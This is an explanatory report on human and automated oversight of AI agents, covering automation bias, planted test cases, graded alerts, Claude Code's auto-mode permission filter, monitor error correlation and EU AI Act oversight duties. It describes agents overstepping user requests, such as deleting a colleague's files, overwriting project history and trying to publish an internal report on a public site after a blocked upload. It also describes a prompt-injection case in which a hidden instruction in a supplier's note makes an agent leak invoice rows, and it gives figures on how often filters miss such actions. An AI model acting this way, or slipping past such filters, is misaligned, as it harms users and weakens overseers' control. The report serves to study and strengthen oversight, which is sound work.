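The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. The experimenters' instruction may not have added much, because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

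Holding operators accountable for the wrong thing, such as the number of cases closed, can do harm. An operator judged only on misses can get a perfect score by pausing the agent at every alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and not letting anyone who benefits from the output approve it. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An operator with 300 alerts and time to review only 96 is in that position.

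To hold operators accountable for accuracy, a manager must also know which of their decisions were accurate. At the refund desk, checking a case could take a week of phone calls, unless it is one the shop planted and already knows the answer to.

### Planted test cases

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fake. The airport can measure the screener's attention because it knows the right answer, and the screener gets immediate feedback. The fake images also make threats appear more common than they are, which helps because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

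*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends something similar for people who approve AI agents' actions. A company would mix synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the requests, and measure how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. For reviewers of AI agents, this is still a proposal. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure the testers' attention, but didn't test whether planting more would improve it.

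At the company whose agent edits customer accounts, an operator who checks 96 edits a day meets a real harm about once every 104 working days. If the company plants two harmful edits a day among the 96, the apparent base rate rises from 0.01% to about 2%, and checking the planted edits takes only about 2% of the operator's reviewing time. If the operator catches around 80% of them, the company would need about 60 planted edits, or six weeks' worth, to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points.

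An operator who expects harm more often will also flag more harmless edits. Suppose the planted cases raise the share of harms the operator catches from 50% to 80%, but also raise the share of harmless edits flagged from 1% to 3%. The company then gets about 670 extra false alarms for each extra harm it catches. Sorting them out at $50 each costs about $33,000, which is worth paying to catch a harm that costs $1 million but not one that costs $5,000.

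Planting cases in short bursts might work better than spreading them through the day. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe's group found that brief practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people search better when targets became rare again. The volunteers searched images, so a company would have to test whether this also works for people reviewing an agent's records.

A planted command must never run, and the operator should learn that it was fake as soon as they answer, before they wake a colleague about it. The company should also plant cases it knows to be harmless, so that an operator can't score well by flagging everything. It should leave all planted cases out of the figures it uses to set the monitor's threshold.

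If most alarming cases turn out to be tests, an operator may mistake a real one for a test. I would worry less about this where a wrong guess has consequences for the operator, but no design removes the problem.

Planted cases also test reviewers only on the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge people's performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to get good at spotting the tests rather than at spotting harm.

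### Alerts that say how likely the problem is

A graded alert has more than one level, so an operator can tell a probable harm from a possible one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four participants, who tracked a target while watching a display of numbers. They found that alerts stating the likelihood of a problem could improve performance on both tasks without necessarily demanding more attention.

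Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a better test with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Both of their alert systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. One showed a red light for all 68. The other showed red for the 16 most likely faults, of which 14 were real, and amber for the remaining 52. Only some participants could check a container before deciding.

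| What people did | Ordinary red alert | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the alert, when they couldn't check | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked first, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Acted without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |

When people couldn't check the alerts, those with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups decided equally well, but people with graded alerts got more of their other work done because they skipped many checks on red alerts. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk later found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that four levels (counting the all-clear) led to fewer wrong decisions than three, and three to fewer than two.

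However, people neglect the lower level of graded alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey say the graded alerts moved the cry-wolf effect to the amber warnings without eliminating it. At the refund desk, the shop could mark the 72 alerts that pass its high threshold as red and the other 228 as amber. Of the red alerts, 50 are correct, compared with only 30 (13%) of the amber ones. An operator with time for 96 alerts could review every red one and 24 amber ones and find about 53 wrongful refusals, instead of the 26 from reviewing alerts at random. But if operators ignored amber alerts altogether, the shop would miss 30 wrongful refusals a day that its monitor had found.

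Graded alerts also depend on the monitor's stated confidence matching how often it is right. The students' red light was right 88% of the time. If a language model rates actions "90% likely to be harmful" and is right only a third of the time, operators will soon stop giving red alerts extra attention. The shop can check this by counting how often alerts at each level turn out to be right.

### What an alert or approval request should show

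Operators also need to see why an action could be harmful, which an agent's next step often doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the file contains more than the totals.

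The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
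| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the agent's steps in plain words, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, with links to the logged events. It didn't show whether the action broke the rules, so the volunteer still had to decide that.

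Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence at all. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, organising the evidence this way made no difference, and people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the fuller displays.

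The fuller displays doubled the time per decision and made the work feel considerably harder. People also refused more legitimate requests. If one request in 10,000 were unsafe and the same rates held, people using the last display instead of the first would refuse about 580 more legitimate requests in every 10,000 requests, and would stop one more unsafe request in about every 32,000. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people approve more readily when harm is rare, but a company should still expect a smaller benefit outside the laboratory.

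A clear but wrong statement of consequences could also cause automation bias. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every claim to link to evidence, and a study of whether people notice false summaries. Their software takes its facts from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. In a test on 120 violations, it still missed seven and couldn't reach a verdict on six.

The refund agent's request could follow the same approach. "Refuse claim? Carrier status: delivered" would become "Refuse a £45 refund. The last scan was at the Leeds depot, with no scan at the customer's address. The customer can appeal for 30 days." An operator could judge that in seconds, if the shop's software can get the scan location.

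The last sentence of that request states whether the action can be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the amount of human review to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since nobody can approve every step of a long task. Hossain's group didn't test whether people take more care when a prompt marks an action as permanent, but the sentence adds only one line of text, so it seems worth including.

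Reviewers can't read everything an agent does in a long task, so they need some way to select what to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a set of test cases for tools that pick out which of a coding agent's decisions a user should verify, such as leaving out a requirement or changing what the code does. A good tool would save a lot of reading, but if the tool chose poorly, it would direct the reviewer away from the harmful decision.

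### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's answer can worsen over-reliance, and they help mainly when the answer is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations helped only in that case.

The mazes used in those five studies illustrate the reason. A hard maze takes a while to solve, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and notice where it crosses a wall. A paragraph explaining why the route is good would be much less useful. The refund agent's explanation, that the carrier shows the parcel as delivered, has a similar weakness. A map marking the parcel's last scan would be easier to check.

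*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns this into a rule for software makers: "verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". A shop can't literally meet that rule, since nothing takes less effort than clicking "approve", but it can get closer by putting the depot scan next to the button instead of three screens away.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence. A company that tests a new interface should therefore measure how many errors people miss, as well as how quickly they work and how confident they feel.

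### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a design that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer. Other examples include making people wait for the answer or request it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did.

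People liked the most effective designs least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), so the operators who most need help may benefit least.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. In another study, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when shown only part of the AI's solution than when given no explanation, and even less likely when shown the whole solution. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance.

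At the refund desk, the operator could read the delivery record and enter a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation. Suppose this adds three minutes to each five-minute review, so the operator gets through 60 alerts a day instead of 96. If the operator used to recognise 60% of the wrongful refusals among the alerts they opened, they would now have to recognise 96% to find as many as before. Forced judgement therefore makes most sense for a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether an agent may change a live database, and would waste time on routine refunds.

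### Workload, shifts and routing

All of these remedies except graded alerts tend to take more of the operator's time, so they can fail if the operator has no time to spare. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum review load for each person and each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company has to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. If the refund shop had two operators, they could review 192 alerts a day, so at the current rate of alerts the shop would have to limit the agent to 6,400 claims a day instead of 10,000. Few managers would like that limit, but without it, nobody would have time to review some of the decisions the monitor flags.

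The company could detect when reviewers are overloaded by tracking how long requests wait, how long people spend on each and how often they catch planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That pattern could mean that reviewers are tired or that they are getting better at the job, and how often they catch the planted errors would help to tell which.

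They also recommend enforced breaks, rotating between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. The vigilance experiments support short shifts, since much of the decline came in the first 15 minutes. But those experiments don't establish how long someone should review AI agents before stopping, and breaks can only restore the attention people started with. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so they would probably still have approved most of them with perfectly timed breaks.

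The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This would free up reviewers' time, but doing so safely takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent does harm in fewer than one action in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 actions in a row without harm. Reviewers would also have to check those actions properly, because a clean record proves very little if they approve everything.

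Conklin and colleagues propose submarine software that would hold back minor alerts when the crew is busy. It would estimate workload from data the vessel already collects, such as its depth, the number of nearby contacts and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. The software would estimate the danger of a cyberattack separately, so that a busy crew still hears about serious threats, and would keep a record of every alert it withheld.

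The design is still untested, and Conklin and colleagues recognise that an operator who sees fewer alerts may start to trust the software too much. They propose sending some cases for human review at random, even when the software could handle them. A refund shop could try a simpler version by holding low-severity alerts whenever the queue exceeds an hour's work and having someone check a sample of them the next morning.

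## Using a second AI to sort alerts or decide in place of people

If a company gets more alerts than its staff can review, it can give part of the job to a second AI. The second AI can rank alerts or dismiss some before a person sees any. Or it can block an agent's harmful actions itself and call a person only when the agent gets stuck.

Sorting could help the refund desk a lot. Suppose a second AI dismisses 90% of the monitor's false alarms and 10% of its correct alerts. The operator then gets 94 alerts a day instead of 300, few enough for one person to review them all. That review would find 72 wrongful refusals, compared with 26 from opening 96 of the 300 at random.

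The second AI also dismisses eight correct alerts, which nobody would then review. If it ranked the alerts instead, an operator with time to spare could still review those least likely to be correct. An organization that lets the AI dismiss alerts should have someone check a sample of them. About one in 26 dismissed alerts is correct, so an operator who checked ten a day would find a correct one every two or three days.

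The sample matters most when the second AI's mistakes follow a pattern. An AI that reads the same "delivered" record as the refund agent would find nothing wrong with the depot refusals, and might dismiss every alert about them. Similarly, in two tests of Anthropic's internal monitoring, the stage that filters out false alarms also removed most of the genuine detections.

### How auto mode handles an action

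Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, uses Anthropic's two-stage filter to block actions itself. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, sets out how the software decides about each action:

1. It applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular actions.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, since the user can review those edits later.
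3. It sends nearly everything else to the filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

The filter's quick first check and slower second check both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the filter to approve an action, and the results of earlier commands because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Adding the explanations and results made the filter worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

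This avoids an operator trusting a tidy explanation, but it also hides useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the filter can't check whether the agent got the number from a search or made it up.

In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The filter blocked this, and the user got a prompt about what to do next. More often, the agent finds another way by itself after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on.

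Scattered false alarms would rarely cause this handover, because at the filter's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false blocks. But false blocks can cluster, and Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the filter lacks information about the user's systems. So many of the prompts that follow a handover are probably false alarms too.

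The handover is also a weak defence against an agent that keeps attempting harmful actions. If the agent tried three in a row, and the filter had an independent 17% chance of missing each, there would be a 43% chance that at least one went through before anyone got a prompt.

When no user is present, there may be nobody to alert. In March 2026 Anthropic said auto mode would end an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, however, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A company that leaves agents running overnight should therefore set up its own alert for repeated blocks.

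### The comparison from May and June 2026

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

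Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or given their agents different work. Some manual users had also written rules that let broad classes of command run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so part of the gap could come from commands that nobody reviewed.

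Looking only at flagged sessions can make two equally safe modes appear different. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety software flags all 63 in each mode. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The bias could also run the other way, because auto-mode sessions may be longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm in each.

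The grading model could also have favoured auto mode. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would count that harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%.

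The comparison is consistent with the experiment on 1,053 testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands that the filter blocked. Auto mode is probably safer than the habitual clicking it replaces, but the field figures can't show how much safer. Anthropic could get a better estimate by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and hiding the mode from whoever grades the sessions.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence for the filter is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as a sign that the filter is useful. But if a typical session had 26 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be enough to cause a block in about 10% of sessions. In an outside test of hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguards,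 so the filter had very little room to improve the result.

### Vague instructions

The filter does much worse when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent test in which it missed 81% of unauthorised actions, introduced a benchmark for such cases called AmPermBench. Its 128 tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out old files and code branches. According to the paper, this result and Anthropic's own 17% miss rate reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other.

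In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's filter missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Qwen Code's missed 80% and Codex's missed 93%. None of the three filters was clearly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the filter approves the action. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules like this one, which weren't in the request or anything else the agent had read.

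Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the filters judge the same actions again.

| Filter | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

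Much of the original failure therefore came from missing information, and a person who knew only what was in the request might have approved the same deletions. But this doesn't fully excuse Claude Code's filter. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a vague request should lead to more blocks.

Using a stronger model in the filters didn't reliably reduce misses. Codex's and Qwen Code's filters missed slightly more with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's filter wrongly blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23.

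More evidence helped once the filter knew the limits. In a version of the test that used the same procedure for every model, filters missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they couldn't see the results of earlier commands, and 4% when they could. Anthropic's decision to hide those results protects the filter from hostile text but probably makes it somewhat less accurate on cases like these.

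The agents also behaved better when they reran the tasks with the limits stated, attempting no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether users could write such sentences themselves.

Even a precise request can have effects the user didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database update that also deleted three tables. The user had requested the update, and auto mode allowed it. The paper's own system, which first tries a command in an isolated environment and shows the filter what changed, blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. The system typically took about three seconds per decision.

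### When the filter and the agent make the same mistakes

In each of the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the filter and the agent used models from the same company, and in Qwen Code they used the same model. The filter and agent may therefore share faults.

Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own work earlier in the conversation than when it appeared in a new one. In one test, ratings made in a new conversation ranked working code above broken code 99% of the time, compared with 89% when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it.

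Simply telling a model that it had written something did not cause this bias. A filter that judges the agent's commands from outside the conversation should therefore avoid most of it, even if it uses the same model as the agent. But the filter would still lack any knowledge that the model lacks, such as what the shop's new delivery firm means by "delivered".

Another partial remedy is to use several different monitors, including older models, as OpenAI says it does for its internal coding agents. This helps less the more often the monitors miss the same actions. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of harmful actions, and an action counts as caught if either raises an alert. Together they miss 2.9% if their misses are independent, but 17% if they miss exactly the same actions.

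*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this overlap on a simpler task, where two models judged whether the same claims were true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If the two monitors' errors were equally correlated, both would miss about 6.4% of harmful actions. The second monitor would still be well worth having, but more than twice as many harms would get past both monitors as would if their errors were independent.

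Mixing model families lowered the correlation in that study but did not shrink the models' shared blind spot. This can happen when the more different model is also less accurate. If the second monitor missed 30% of harmful actions and the correlation were only 0.08, the pair would still miss about 6.5%. Similarly, OpenAI's older models are less likely to share a new agent's faults but may be worse at understanding what it did.

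### Trusting the filter

People may come to trust the filter as they once trusted the agent. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave agents working for hours, so users see less of what their agents do. Anthropic's tests compared the filter with people, but didn't measure how well people notice a harm that the filter lets through. People may often miss such harms, since the flight-simulator volunteers noticed only a third of the failures of a consistently reliable system.

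People may not scrutinize prompts much more closely when a model has screened them first. In Yan's experiment on supervising an assistant for a day, a model screened the 18 actions for a third group, of 44 people. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Oversteps therefore made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for people who had to approve every action. The group still approved 46% of the oversteps, about the same as the 40% in the other group.

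If the model had blocked all ten actions itself, it would have stopped every overstep but also three actions the user needed. Blocking may therefore work better than asking when the agent can easily find another way or the user can easily reverse the block. But the model made only one decision about each action, and it might have flagged fewer if flagging had meant blocking.

Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes changes and accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The average player of the command-approval game caught about two thirds of dangerous commands while looking for threats, compared with 83% to 89% for the filter. A reviewer who knows the system well and has few changes to review might do better than the filter.

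### Rules that users write in advance

Users can put this advice into practice with rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a "deny" rule blocks an action before the filter checks it, and neither the filter nor a later request from the user can override it. An "ask" rule always sends the action to the user. The filter also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but these limits can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

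With an "ask" rule, the user's answer appears to replace the filter's check instead of adding to it, because in the documented order of decisions, the first step that matches an action settles it. This is an improvement if the user reads the prompt, but if the user approves it out of habit, the rule has removed the better safeguard from the most dangerous actions.

Yan's experiment suggests that people overuse "ask". The group whose actions a model had screened blocked 54% of oversteps, compared with 40% for participants who wrote rules in advance and 60% for people who approved everything. The difference between the model-screened group and the rules group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The result was similar without the people Yan added to the rules group after random assignment, though that left only 16 people in the group.

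In the rules group, participants themselves had approved most of the oversteps that went ahead, while "never" rules stopped all 31 of the oversteps they covered. Every request for private information that day was an overstep, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any appropriate requests, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Another 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they couldn't have known what requests were coming. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

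Rules written in advance weakened protection in Yan's experiment, while stated limits greatly improved it in the tests by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because most of Yan's participants postponed the decision, whereas the sentences added in Yang's tests settled it. People can write such a sentence only if they know the limit beforehand. The refund shop could easily have forbidden its agent to delete open claims, but nobody there would have written a rule about depots before customers started complaining.

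## What the law requires of monitoring, human oversight and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to monitor their AI systems, put competent people in charge of them and report serious incidents, but most of these duties don't apply yet. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

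These rules almost certainly don't apply to the refund agent, even if the shop has EU customers, because refund decisions aren't among the uses the Act lists. They do apply to a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. The bank's staff have much the same problem as the refund operator, because they see a score that looks certain and have little time to check it.

### Four articles of the AI Act

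The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm develops the scoring system and sells it to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Software firm | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Bank | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works |
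| 72 | Software firm | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |
| 73 | Software firm | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names.

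Article 26 also requires the bank to suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities.

A serious incident is one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A fault that refused loans to women more often than to equally qualified men would probably qualify, but one that refused loans to thousands of people at random might not.

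### Which duties apply today

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, like the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

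Articles 72 and 73 of the Act were not postponed, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The software firm therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one quality management standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and are still working on the other standards.

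The bank already has to follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the automated score had decisively determined the final decision, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. A loan officer's approval may not count as human involvement if the officer approves whatever the system recommends.

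### Who is responsible for automation bias

The software firm must make it possible for loan officers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the firm controls the screen design and instructions, while the bank controls workload, training and working conditions. If the bank gives each loan officer 200 applications a day, the firm can do little to change that workload.

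Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier still think it plausible to read the two articles together, which would mean the bank must also make its staff aware of the bias as far as it controls the causes. Until a court or a standard settles this, the bank could argue that the bias is the firm's responsibility.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the firm can't meet its duty just by adding a paragraph to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The experiments on training support them, since most students who had only heard that an aid could fail still missed its first failure. A company can therefore make its staff aware of automation bias without reducing it much. Giving each loan officer fewer applications can reduce the bias even if the officers' awareness of it stays the same.

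The duty could also lead the firm to encourage too much distrust of its system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may protect themselves by encouraging people to overrule the system, for instance by attaching a note of doubt to its results. If loan officers then reject good recommendations, this harms the bank and its applicants, not the firm that wrote the note.

Some systems may escape these duties because the Act lets providers decide for themselves that certain systems aren't high-risk. These include some that review an assessment a person has already completed, such as software a school might use to comment on grades a teacher has given. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system even when it is only meant to support them. They would require providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

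### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a list of mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It includes these six:

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
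| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A health chatbot failed to recognise signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | English police often followed an algorithm's rating of suspects |
| The people overseeing the system have the authority to decide | An advisory group couldn't change an algorithm that set school grades |
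| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automated controls |

The 737 MAX crashes are weak evidence about how well people work with automation they understand, because the pilots had little information or training about the automated controls.

The second assumption matters most for alerts. The refund agent did not hand over the depot cases, because it treated parcels marked "delivered" as ordinary. A law that relies on the system to identify its own unusual cases would miss this kind of fault.

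The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This is sensible because it doesn't depend on proving what any one employee was thinking. A bank that uses such a system for loans, for example, would have to show that its safeguards work even if its loan officers accept nearly every recommendation.

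### Proving that bias caused a decision

If the bank approves a loan on the system's advice and the borrower can't afford it, a court may have to decide whether automation bias was to blame. The loan officer might have followed the system without thinking, or might have read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts will rarely be able to tell which from a single decision. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the bank's records for signs of inattention, such as decisions made within seconds.

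Courts may also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold.

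An experiment could partly solve the proof problem. The bank could prepare loan applications that its staff should reject. Some loan officers would see each one with a wrong recommendation to approve it, and others would see it with no recommendation. Suppose the officers wrongly approve 10 of 100 applications without the advice and 30 of 100 with it. The advice would then account for about 20 of the 30 wrong approvals, assuming it never prevented one. If the borrower's case resembled those in the experiment, there would be about a 67% chance that the advice caused the mistake.

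That estimate is rough. With 100 applications in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 83%. The bank would need about three times as many applications to be reasonably sure that it was above half. At ten minutes each, reviewing 600 applications would take 100 hours, plus the work of preparing them.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each company's oversight could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant because of the cost. They propose that the technical standards either refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with new findings, or include a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be cheaper, but a company could complete it without finding out whether its staff catch mistakes.

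For a large bank, 100 hours is not much. A testable duty could require it to show that its staff catch at least 80% of planted errors under their normal workload. With 100 planted errors, they would have to catch at least 87 for the bank to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. The duty would also need to limit how many correct recommendations staff reject.

The Act has one oversight rule that an inspector can easily check. Two competent people must separately verify a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But two signatures don't show that anyone looked carefully, since two-person crews in the cockpit experiments made as many errors as people working alone. Separate verification may help if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

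### Reporting deadlines and what starts the clock

Separate reporting rules cover large AI developers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

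| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
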